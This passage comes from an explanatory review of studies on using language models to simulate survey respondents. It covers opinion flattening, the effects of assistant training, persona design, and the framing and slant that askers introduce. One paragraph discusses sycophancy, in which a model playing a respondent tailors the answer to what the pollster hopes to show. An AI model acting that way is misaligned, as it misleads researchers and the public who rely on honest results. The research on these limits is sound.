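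The models also exaggerated the link between philosophers' specialities and their views. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the simulations, the difference averaged 69 points. In four models' simulations, specialists in the philosophy of biology were also more likely to think that being the same person over time is a biological matter, by an average of 43 points, although the survey found no significant difference.

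This pattern is over-determination applied to experts. A philosopher of biology may well reject the biological view of personal identity, having thought about it more than most people. The model links "biology" in the persona to "biological" in the answer, much as models in the European study relied on values worded like the question.

Each of the specialities in question had fewer than five members among the 277 philosophers, so the case for exaggeration depends on the larger survey. GPT-5.1 produced a correlation of 0.88 between specialising in the philosophy of religion and believing in God. Shi and Haupt count this association as accurate, and such specialists are indeed far more likely to be theists. But the paper reports no correlation above 0.29 between any speciality and any view in the larger survey, so GPT-5.1 may have exaggerated this association too.

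The real philosophers also answered only 19% of the questions on average. If they had skipped questions at random, about 10 of the 277 would have answered both questions in any given pair. Correlations based on so few people are very uncertain, so even a perfect simulation would match them poorly. This probably explains some of the weak agreement between the simulated and human correlations, which was 0.16 at best.

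Shi and Haupt tried to repair one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The preferred answer was a philosopher's real position, and the other was its opposite. Fine-tuning brought the overall range of correlations between questions much closer to the human range, reducing the divergence by 60%. But the answers became less varied, and the model gave all the philosophers the same answer on 15 questions. Training on each philosopher's position as the right answer may have taught the model which positions are popular instead of how philosophers differ. The researchers mention this possibility but did not test it, and the small number of training examples may also have been a cause.

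### Similar averages and greater coherence

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They simulated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science, mainly with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The real participants had rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with 30 statements about whether science describes reality, such as "Electrons exist". On a typical statement, the simulated average differed from the real one by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about equally well on the physicists.

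These results are compatible with Shi and Haupt's, because the simulated participants also disagreed with each other much less than the real ones did. The standard deviation of the simulated ratings was smaller than that of the real ratings by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The real ratings were often near one end of the scale or spread evenly across it, while the simulated ratings clustered around a middle value.

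Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the simulated participants more coherent. They treated 22 of the statements as either for or against *scientific realism*, the view that science reveals what the world is really like. A coherent realist should agree with the first kind and disagree with the second. To calculate coherence, they reversed the ratings of the statements against realism and measured how much each participant's ratings then varied:

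coherence = 50 − standard deviation of the participant's ratings

On a scale with a maximum of 50, simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher than real ones, and simulated philosophers scored 5.0 points higher. The researchers suggest, admittedly as a provocation, that machines may be better philosophers than humans.

A less flattering explanation is that the formula rewards participants who avoid the ends of the scale, as the simulated ones did. A committed realist who rates every statement for realism at 100 and every statement against it at 0 scores 50, but so does a participant who takes no position and rates every statement at 50. A physicist who is certain that electrons exist but doubts that current theories are true might rate half the statements at 100 and half at 40. Her standard deviation would be 30, so she would score only 20, although her position is reasonable. Even real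 coherence would not show that anyone had thought the matter through, as a later section discusses.

### Whole sets of answers

Correlations describe pairs of questions, not a person's whole set of opinions. The respondent coverage gap, described earlier, measures how far real people's complete sets of answers are from the nearest simulated ones, with 1 as the ideal. Kumagae and Kaneko included a baseline, called a latent class model, that closely resembles the imaginary county. It assumes that each respondent belongs to one of two classes, which differ only in how likely their members are to choose each answer.

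| Respondent coverage gap | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Six language models, answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

A two-class model, which divides the public into only two camps, came closer to real people than any of the six language models, even after the researchers corrected the language models' answer shares. Like the other baselines, it had the advantage of access to the real answers. The copula, which also matches the correlations between pairs of questions, did better still, so real opinions have more structure than two camps can capture.

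Kumagae and Kaneko also found that a common kind of test can miss this structure entirely. Williams and colleagues had proposed a score for how well a simulation reproduces the relations between questions, but it depends only on how each demographic group answers each question. If Ruth and her neighbours wrote their answers on slips of paper and shuffled the slips separately for every question, each of them would end up with a random mixture of other people's opinions, and the score would not change. On the World Values Survey, simulated respondents whose answers were drawn at random from their group's totals scored 0.994 out of 1, while two halves of the real sample scored 0.995. A high score therefore doesn't show that any simulated person has a believable combination of views.

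The six models got people's combinations of opinions wrong in different ways. Gemma-4-12B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B kept to typical combinations of answers and left out unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b instead produced some combinations unlike anyone's in the sample.

Neither simulating more people nor using stronger models solved the problem. The researchers extrapolated that three of the models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones to bring the gap down to 1. When they used larger models from OpenAI and Google, or let a model reason for longer before answering, the gap often shrank, but the simulated people also moved closer to typical respondents. Such a sample is likely to leave out people with mixed views, such as a Republican who wants to tax the rich and regulate the banks.

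## How much of the distortion comes from assistant training?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blamed flattening on the way language models learn. They argued that a model trained to find the most likely text will give a group's most likely answer. If they are right, every language model flattens people, and the pollster can do little about it. But if assistant training is the cause, a base model might portray Ruth more faithfully than a chatbot.

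### What the training objective rewards

During the first stage of training, developers adjust a model's parameters to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*. This is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that really came next). Suppose the training text contains 100 documents in which an older rural Republican gives a view of a wind farm, and 70 oppose it while 30 support it. If the model gives "oppose" the probability q, its loss is

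L(q) = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q). The table compares this loss with accuracy, the share of documents that would match answers sampled from the model.

| Probability given to "oppose" | Cross-entropy loss (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 70% |
| 1.00 | infinite | 70% |

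A model again gets the highest accuracy by always giving the most common answer. But this increases its cross-entropy loss, because the loss on the 30 supporters becomes very large when the model gives their answer a probability near zero. The cross-entropy objective alone therefore doesn't encourage flattening.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation, builds a case for base models on this argument. Many different people wrote the training text, so a model that fits it well has to reproduce a mixture of their voices. If z stands for everything about the speaker that the text leaves unstated, the chance of an utterance u in a context c is

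p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c), summed over possible speakers z.

With unlimited, representative text and complete training, the model's probabilities would approach this mixture. Kang claims only that a model's output is roughly what it would be if the model calculated the sum explicitly.

An early result fits the argument. Argyle and colleagues used a base version of GPT-3 to simulate voters, and the simulated answers to four survey items varied almost exactly as much as real voters' answers.

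### Where the narrowing can enter

Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways. One is that the documents may not represent the people. If opponents of wind farms write most of the letters to newspapers, a county where 70% of people oppose them may appear 95% opposed in the text, and a perfectly trained model will give "oppose" a probability of 95%.

Scarce training text, by contrast, can erase the difference between groups and overstate the disagreement within each. Suppose one small group splits 70–30 on a question and another splits 30–70, but the training data contains too little about either for the model to tell them apart. Its best prediction for both is 50–50.

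A low temperature also narrows the answers. A setting of 0.5, for example, turns 70–30 into 84–16.

Then there is assistant training. Developers often train a model to earn high ratings while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result of that process has a known form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward makes "oppose" three times as heavy relative to "support", a 70–30 split against becomes 210 to 30, or 87.5–12.5. If it favours "support" by the same factor, the split becomes 70 to 90, or 44–56, and the majority is now in support. So assistant training can move a group's average as well as shrink its disagreement, and the direction depends on what raters liked. The raters judged how well an assistant replied, without input from Ruth's neighbours.

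### Questions that unite people and questions that divide them

To find out how much this matters, researchers compare models before and after assistant training. The broadest comparison comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, who combined 20 datasets on opinions, economic choices, moral dilemmas and other behaviour, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. In its simplest form, the score is

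S = 100 × (1 − distance from the real shares / distance of equal shares from the real shares)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a 70–30 split, a prediction of 80–20 scores 50, 90–10 scores 0 (the same as 50–50), and 100–0 scores −50.

Hu and colleagues compared the scores of base models and their instruction-tuned versions across 13 pairs. They grouped the questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all the options are equally popular. Where people mostly agreed, the tuned models scored up to 40 points higher than the base models. This gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94 across the groups of questions, and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8. On the most divisive questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

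With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76–24. The imaginary 70–30 question has slightly higher entropy, which puts it among the questions where tuning starts to do harm.

A further analysis found that, on average, tuning lowered scores by 1.74 points by making predictions less spread out but raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, probably because the models followed instructions better. Among larger models, the tuned versions scored clearly higher. For example, the tuned Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base model 13.3. The best of all 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

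However, the base and tuned models performed different tasks. Hu and colleagues took the base models' predictions from the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to write out percentages, because tuned models do better that way. The tuned models were estimating a group's answers, whereas a pollster who has a chatbot play Ruth and her neighbours relies on emulation. A chatbot could correctly estimate that a county is split 70–30 and still give the same answer every time it plays a resident. *SimBench* therefore probably understates the narrowing the pollster would see.

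Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each training stage measures the mismatch between a model and its target. The first stage penalises the model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people write, so the model has to cover the full range of what they write. Training on rewards penalises it for producing what raters dislike, and far less for leaving out some of what they like. This explanation is incomplete, because a model flexible enough to match its target exactly would do so under either measure. Some of the narrowing must therefore come from the target, which already favours highly rated answers, or from training that ends before the model matches the target.

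### Writing the user's side of a conversation

Kang compared base and tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on a task closer to emulation. The models wrote a person's next turn in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and trip-planning dialogues.

One test uses *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that had learned the true distribution would have the same perplexity on human text as on its own. The table converts the dissertation's results for Reddit into perplexities.

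| | Human text | The model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Both tuned models assigned human text a lower likelihood than their base versions did, and their own text a much higher one. (A sentence in the dissertation says tuned models give their own outputs very low likelihood, but its table shows the reverse.) The drop for human text was small in Mistral and far larger in Qwen, which also had reinforcement learning for reasoning. The tuned Qwen concentrated its probability on a narrow range of text that people rarely write.

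The base models also seem to err, but towards too much variety, because their own text was less predictable to them than human text was. The gap in predictability was smaller for the tuned Mistral than for its base version. Part of the difference between base and tuned models may come from the prompt, since the tuned models were instructed to simulate the user and the base models were given only the conversation.

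The trip-planning dialogues illustrate the narrowing. Each person had a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, a real participant and a base model both said they were fine and thanked the speaker. A tuned model replied that it was well, that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, and that outdoor seating would be best. It behaved like an ideal customer, volunteering everything the assistant needed.

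An automatic annotator found 2.8 to 6.6 stated wishes per turn from tuned models, about 0.9 from people, and 0.9 to 1.2 from base models. Kang notes that the tuned models tended to copy the wording of the list, which made their wishes easier to detect, so these figures exaggerate the difference.

Base models had a smaller advantage in the order of conversational moves, such as requesting something and then supplying a detail. In booking dialogues, the distance between model and human three-move sequences was 0.33 for Mistral's base version and 0.35 for its tuned version. For Qwen2.5-14B, the tuned version was very slightly closer to the human sequences.

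### Preference training on its own

Assistant training has several parts. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tried to isolate the effect of one part, training on preferences between answers. They compared pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, both models had learned to follow instructions, but only one had then learned from the preferences of people or of another AI system.

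The aim was to test whether a simulated population contains different minds or only one mind whose answers vary. In the underlying human study, people chose the colour they associated with each of 199 words, and later chose again. If everyone shares the same loose association with "obligation", two people's choices will differ about as much as one person's first and second choices. If people have firm but different associations, their choices will differ more from each other's than from their own earlier ones. Each word's score is based on the gap between the variation across people and the variation within one person, and the human average was 15.82.

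No model came near that figure. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, a significant but small effect, so most of the shortfall in this task must have another source. Murthy and colleagues also asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. For humans, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' figures by 0.08. The two models based on Gemma were exceptions to the general pattern.

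Personas describing a person's race, gender, home town, age and job increased the variety of responses less than unrelated or scrambled text placed before the question did. The variety produced by such text is hard to interpret, because people's idea of a penguin, for example, doesn't depend on reading scrambled sentences first.

The experiment can't show whether base models do better, because its only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left out its results.

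### Removing refusals

Safety training in particular may distort simulations by making models avoid sensitive answers. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested three models and versions of them altered to remove refusals. Each model received a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and predicted the same person's answers to 14 others. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers.

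| | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, refusals removed | Spread, ordinary | Spread, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Removing refusals increased the spread in one model and reduced it in the other two. If refusals were suppressing real disagreement, the spread should have increased. No model became more accurate overall. On the most sensitive question, whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, Gemma3's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 18.5%, while gpt-oss's fell from 28.2% to 18.6%.

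This is weak evidence about assistant training as a whole, because a model with its refusals removed keeps everything else it learned from that training. The prompts also included the population's answer shares, which may have kept the answers varied in every version.

The study's statistical baseline was a random forest, a standard prediction method that involves no assistant training. It was more accurate than any of the language models, at 58.3%, but its predictions had a spread of only 0.72. Any method that makes a single best guess for each person will tend towards typical answers. Some of the flattening in simulated surveys therefore comes from treating the task as prediction, whatever the model's training.

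### What an assistant-flavoured answer looks like

Besides narrowing simulations, assistant training changes their character. It can make them warmer, which would fit the unusually positive self-descriptions that Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues found in simulated participants. It can also shift their politics: Kang cites several studies in which tuned models leaned towards the positions of American liberals, which is a problem for anyone simulating Ruth.

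Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give clearer examples in *The Assistant Axis*. When they told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they told it that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". The models often combined such professional roles with their identity as an AI. For example, they offered a lawyer's help while stating that they were language models.

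Sometimes the model accepts the role but softens it. In one test, a prompt cast Llama 3.3 70B as an environmental extremist who promotes violence. After the researchers strengthened the model's assistant character, by a method described below, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. Although this is a good outcome for safety, a researcher who reads only the answer might conclude that extremists are more moderate than they are.

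*SimBench* may show some of the same effect. On a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, such as a willingness to manipulate others, all five of its best models predicted people's answers less accurately than if they had assumed every answer was equally common. Hu and colleagues suggest that assistant training makes models less able to portray people with unpopular traits. But the same models also failed to predict how funny people find jokes, and GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, so the unpopularity of a trait can't be the whole explanation.

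The models tested on the benchmark also did worse with specific groups than with whole populations. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so these losses are probably near the maximum. They reported the losses only for tuned models, so it is unclear whether base models have as much trouble simulating religious people.

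### The Assistant as one character among many

Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as one character that training refines, which would give these symptoms a shared explanation. On this view, a chatbot that plays Ruth might switch from the Assistant to a different character, in which case its Ruth should resemble a base model's. Or the Assistant might perform Ruth, and then its mannerisms would appear in every persona.

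Lu and colleagues studied how three models with openly available parameters represent the Assistant internally. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to pirate and ghost. They recorded the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it produces to represent what it is processing. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most.

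The main direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and figures such as bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The models' default character was almost at the edge of the first end, whereas it fell in the middle range on other directions. The researchers then defined the *Assistant Axis* as

axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average activation across the other roles

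*Steering* means adding some of this axis to a model's activations, or subtracting some, while it writes. When steered slightly away from the Assistant, the Qwen model that had named Alibaba as its origin wrote instead that the economist was born in São Paulo. When steered further, models often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The axis affects whether a model fully takes on a role, but weakening the Assistant doesn't by itself make the portrayal accurate, since Qwen invented the economist's birthplace and would have to invent Ruth's too.

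Part of the axis seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant, completions of "My job is to" more often described therapists, consultants and other helpers, and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions about character more often included traits such as kindness. This supports the idea that assistant training builds on helpful human characters already present in the base model. The drop in religious completions may also be relevant to *SimBench*'s heavy losses on religious groups, though neither study tested for a link.

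### Slipping out of a role

Lu and colleagues also tracked models over long conversations. Another AI system played the user, and the model under test had no instructions about its role. The model stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the conversation concerned coding or writing. It moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed it about its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before.

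These experiments measured how the model slips out of the Assistant persona, but the pollster needs to know whether it would stay in character as Ruth. The latest message mattered in these experiments, which suggests that the model could easily slip out of that role too. A practical question about the cost of turbines might make it sound like a consultant, even if it had sounded like Ruth a moment earlier. This is a conjecture, because nobody in these conversations had asked the model to be a particular person.

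Lu and colleagues measured which character a model adopts, not variety, so Kang goes further than their evidence in citing the axis as the place where the variety of tuned models collapses. A model could stop playing the Assistant completely and still play every rural Republican in the same way.

Making the Assistant more stable may make a model worse at simulating people. Lu and colleagues kept models' activations from falling below a typical Assistant level, which cut harmful answers to prompts that misuse personas by nearly 60%. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence hardly changed, but the researchers did not test how well the restricted models portrayed ordinary people. If a convincing Ruth requires activations far from the Assistant's, the same restriction would make her sound more like a chatbot.

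## Does the simulated person absorb the asker's framing?

Two pollsters could simulate Ruth with the same model and get opposite answers because they wrote different prompts. An asker can influence the answer in four ways, each illustrated here with a pair of prompts.

| Route | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | Should the county allow the wind farm? | Should the county forbid the wind farm? |
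| Hints about the expected answer | We expect most people here to support the wind farm. Do you? | We expect most people here to oppose the wind farm. Do you? |
| Choice of facts for the persona | You are a retired nurse with four grandchildren. | You are a retired nurse and a strong Republican. |
| Inferences about why a detail is there | The company offers each household $200 a year. Do you support the wind farm? | The company offers each household $2,000 a year. Do you support the wind farm? |

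In the last pair, the larger payment might suggest that the turbines would stand closer to Ruth's house, so a different answer wouldn't necessarily show that money changed her mind.

Real people also react to how a question is framed, so a faithful simulation should shift in the same direction and by the same amount. If a leading question would sway Ruth slightly, a simulated Ruth who ignores it or gives in completely is wrong.

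### Wording and order

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether models share five known human reactions to the form of a question. For example, people tend to agree with any statement in a survey and favour options near the top of a written list. The paper also tested three changes that don't affect people's answers, such as typing errors. It used 2,578 pairs of questions, and nine models answered each version 50 times.

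No model reacted as people do on all five sets of questions, and every model changed its answers significantly after some of the harmless changes. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to human behaviour, but harmless changes still affected it on three of the five. Assistant training seemed to make the models less like people. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to most changes that sway people. Where a harmless change affected both versions, the chat version reacted more in 23 of 29 comparisons.

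People with firm opinions are also harder to sway, but in seven of the nine models the size of the shift was unrelated to how divided the model's original answers were. These models are now old, and they answered without personas. The comparison with earlier human studies covered only the direction of each shift, not its size.

The order of the options can affect a model's answer more than the question does. Suppose a model chooses the option labelled "A" 70% of the time, regardless of its content. Support for the wind farm then appears to be 70% if "support" is option A and 30% if "oppose" is option A. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which looks like a divided county even though the model's answers didn't depend on the question.

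Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found nearly this pattern in base models. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and averaged the results over different orders of the answer choices. The base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans say no. Models given further training varied more between questions but weren't consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 was the most similar to the human data, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

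This can mislead researchers who want to know whose opinions a model reflects. If a model splits its answers evenly, they will seem closest to those of whichever group is most divided. But the main tests used no personas, so the answers of a model given Ruth's life story might depend more on the question.

Personas don't entirely remove the effect of question order. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had Google's Gemini answer a 36-item questionnaire as more than 1,100 personas, three times in the standard order and once with the items shuffled separately for each persona. Shuffling raised average scores on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30. This shift is an error only to the extent that it differs from the shift that shuffling would cause in real Koreans' answers.

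The asker also chooses the language. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that values worded like the question dominated the answers, but it asked simulated people from 28 countries all its questions in English. It did not test the questions in the languages of the national questionnaires.

### How far a message should move people

Bang and colleagues measured the size of such effects in both people and models. In the experiment they used, Americans read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated federal spending in five areas. The researchers simulated 400 respondents for each message. They measured the shift in ratings in units of the standard deviation of the answers people gave without a message.

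| | Average shift on the topic of the message |
|---|---|
| Real people | 0.10 |
| Qwen, demographic personas | 0.64 |
| Qwen, latent predispositions | 0.39–0.48 |
| Gemma, demographic personas | 0.45 |
| Gemma, latent predispositions | 0.31 |

If people's ratings of the wind farm had a standard deviation of 30 points, a message that moved real residents by 3 points would move Qwen's simulated residents by 19. Adding the lasting individual leanings described earlier reduced the overreaction, but the shifts were still at least three times as large as the real ones.

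Qwen's demographic personas matched the pattern of the human effects much better than their size. Across the combinations of message and spending area, their shifts correlated at 0.85 with the human ones. Gui and Toubia, whose own experiment appears below, cite a similar finding by Hewitt and colleagues that GPT-4's predicted effects across 70 American studies correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects but were too large. A campaign could therefore use a simulation to guess which of several messages works best, but not to estimate how many votes it would win.

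These results are compatible with the chat models' weak reactions to question wording. A news message adds information about the issue, whereas replacing "allow" with "forbid" adds none, so a model can overreact to the message and underreact to the wording. A pollster therefore can't correct both errors by shrinking every effect by the same factor.

### Hints about the expected answer

*Demand effects* are changes in participants' behaviour caused by their beliefs about what the researcher wants. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's corresponding tendency to agree with a user's apparent views. If an assistant is playing Ruth, its sycophancy could affect her answers.

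An experiment by Tjuatja and colleagues came close to testing this with leading questions. One version of a question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the other began "Wouldn't you agree" that it was more united. Base models were more likely than chat models to change their answers to such questions, which does not support the idea that assistant training makes a model follow every hint. But the second version also changed the answer options, and there was no simulated person whose views could have shifted toward the asker's.

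None of the experiments by Tjuatja and colleagues, Bang and colleagues, or Gui and Toubia varied the asker's stated expectation while keeping the persona and the question fixed, as a clean test would. Suppose 62% of simulated residents support a wind farm when the interviewer says they expect support, and 38% do when the interviewer says they expect opposition, a gap of 24 points. If the same two statements produce a gap of 6 points among real residents, the simulation exaggerates the effect fourfold.

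Such a test should also separate hints the simulated person would hear from hints only the model sees. An interviewer might tell Ruth that most people support the wind farm, and she may reasonably react to that. The pollster might instead write in the model's instructions that they hope to show rural support for wind power. Ruth would never see those instructions, so they should not affect her answer. If they do, the model is tailoring her answer to the pollster.

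### True facts that make a slanted persona

An asker can slant a simulation without saying anything false. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) built personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each persona used the words "You love" for any group the respondent had rated 90 or more out of 100 for warmth, and "You hate" for any group rated 10 or less.

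The researchers then removed political statements in three steps: first the loves and hates, then party membership, and then the respondent's 2020 vote. Every version kept the demographic facts, the respondent's ideology and the issues they considered most important.

With the full persona, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other was 15 points larger than in the survey. When the researchers removed the loves and hates from the persona, the gap fell to the survey's level. But the simulated partisans still almost always judged members of their own party intelligent, honest and generous, and their opponents hypocritical, selfish and mean. Those judgments softened only after the researchers also removed party membership.

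They next placed 500 simulated people on an imitation of Twitter, where they could post and follow each other. With full personas, almost nobody followed anyone from the other party. When they removed the political statements from the personas, cross-party ties approached the 21.5% found among American state legislators on the real site. Removing those statements only from the public profiles other users saw made little difference. The segregation therefore came mainly from the political statements in each simulated person's own instructions, and the demographic facts alone were not enough to produce it.

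Since the demographic facts and stated ideology never changed, the experiment can't show how much each contributes. The real networks are also imperfect standards, because their members are either legislators or people who follow politicians, and both groups are probably more partisan than most users. The researchers don't claim to have found the right persona. Personas without the loves and hates matched the survey's warmth ratings but still formed a segregated network, while the versions that came closest on cross-party ties were too warm towards their opponents.

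Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning surveys into personas. A survey records a person's position on every question, including those the person never thinks about, and a persona turns each answer into an instruction that applies all the time. Adding harmless facts didn't help. When the researchers gave half of the simulated people a love of soccer and the other half a hatred of it, political division stayed the same. As the researchers removed political statements, the simulated people also began to divide over soccer, though never as strongly as they had over politics.

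### When the model chooses the facts

A pollster who has only census data may ask a model to fill in the rest of Ruth's life. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four amounts of model-written detail. The first personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. The second added facts such as income and occupation, the third added subjective traits such as political views and habits, and the fourth were free-form life stories. The study used six models to generate about a million personas.

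The simulated votes moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, the census-based personas came closest to the 2024 election result. With the life stories, every state voted Democratic in the simulation. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, although the models' training text probably included the results. Prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

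The drift also appeared outside elections. With more model-written detail, simulated people increasingly chose the greener and more expensive of two cars, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The study had no human answers to these questions, so it could show that the choices shifted but not that the shift was an error.

The life stories themselves are a possible cause. They were more positive and emotional than the shorter personas. They used many words such as "proud", "love" and "community" and showed few signs of hardship. A model might write Ruth as a proud volunteer who cares about her community's future, and a model may well predict that such a person supports wind power. The pollster would have supplied none of these details but could still mistake them for facts about people like Ruth.

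### Whether the effect of a fact carries over

A careful pollster might test each fact separately before putting it in a persona. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, suggest that such tests have limited value. They measured the effect of 57 attributes, such as age and willingness to take risks, by changing one at a time. If p is the probability of one of two answers, the effect is

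effect = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities with the two values of the attribute. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 if Ruth likes taking risks and 0.50 if she avoids them. The effect is log 1.5 − log 1, or 0.41.

The researchers studied seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model and a version with later training. The researchers estimated how that training changed the effect of each attribute. In some pairs, these estimates helped predict answers to new questions, but estimates borrowed from another pair added little. Rewording the prompt also made the estimates less useful. In all six pairs tested, estimates made with the new wording predicted answers better than the old ones, even after the researchers adjusted the old ones for overall strength. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or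 the country, often weakened the predictions less.

Lengthening the persona had an even larger effect. When the researchers inserted a single trait into a full profile, base models kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. At 5%, the effect of Ruth's attitude to risk would shrink from 0.41 to 0.02, and the difference between the two probabilities would shrink from 10 percentage points to about half a point. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and the figures don't cover chatbots. Still, a fact that matters on its own may not matter in a full life story.

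A model that responds strongly to a persona isn't necessarily more accurate. Zhou and colleagues compared different versions of eight models on American opinion surveys, and in six cases the version that reacted more to personas matched the human answers less well. That version always had later training, so responsiveness may not be the cause, and adjusting the models' confidence removed nearly all the difference in accuracy. But that adjustment can't help when a model gets the direction of a difference between groups wrong. The models got the direction right only 57% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

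### What the model assumes about everything else

In an experiment with people, a researcher can change one fact and keep everything else the same. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) argues that this fails with simulated people, because the model uses the prompt to fill in whatever is left unstated, so changing one fact can change those details too.

Their main example is grocery prices. Suppose a pack of cola costs $4 or $8, and rival brands are either cheap or expensive. The figures below are invented.

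| Chance of buying the cola | Rivals are cheap | Rivals are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| At $4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| At $8 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If rivals are equally likely to be cheap or expensive, and the experimenter changes only the price of the cola, the average chance of buying falls from 0.70 to 0.35. But in most text, prices rise together. Told that the cola costs $4, a model might put a 90% chance on cheap rivals, and told that it costs $8, a 90% chance on expensive ones. The averages are then

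at $4: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.54  
at $8: 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.55

Doubling the price now seems to have no effect, even though every figure in the table says that shoppers dislike high prices. In general, if u stands for the unstated circumstances, the experiment and the simulation calculate different things:

experiment: Σ P(buy | price, u) × P(u)  
simulation: Σ P(buy | price, u) × P(u | price)

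Gui and Toubia tested this with 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. When they had GPT-4o-mini fill in missing details, raising the current price led it to give higher prices for a competing product and for the customer's last purchase, which had already happened. They then compared the model's simulated purchases with those of about 1,000 Americans. The Americans bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought most at middling prices, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero.

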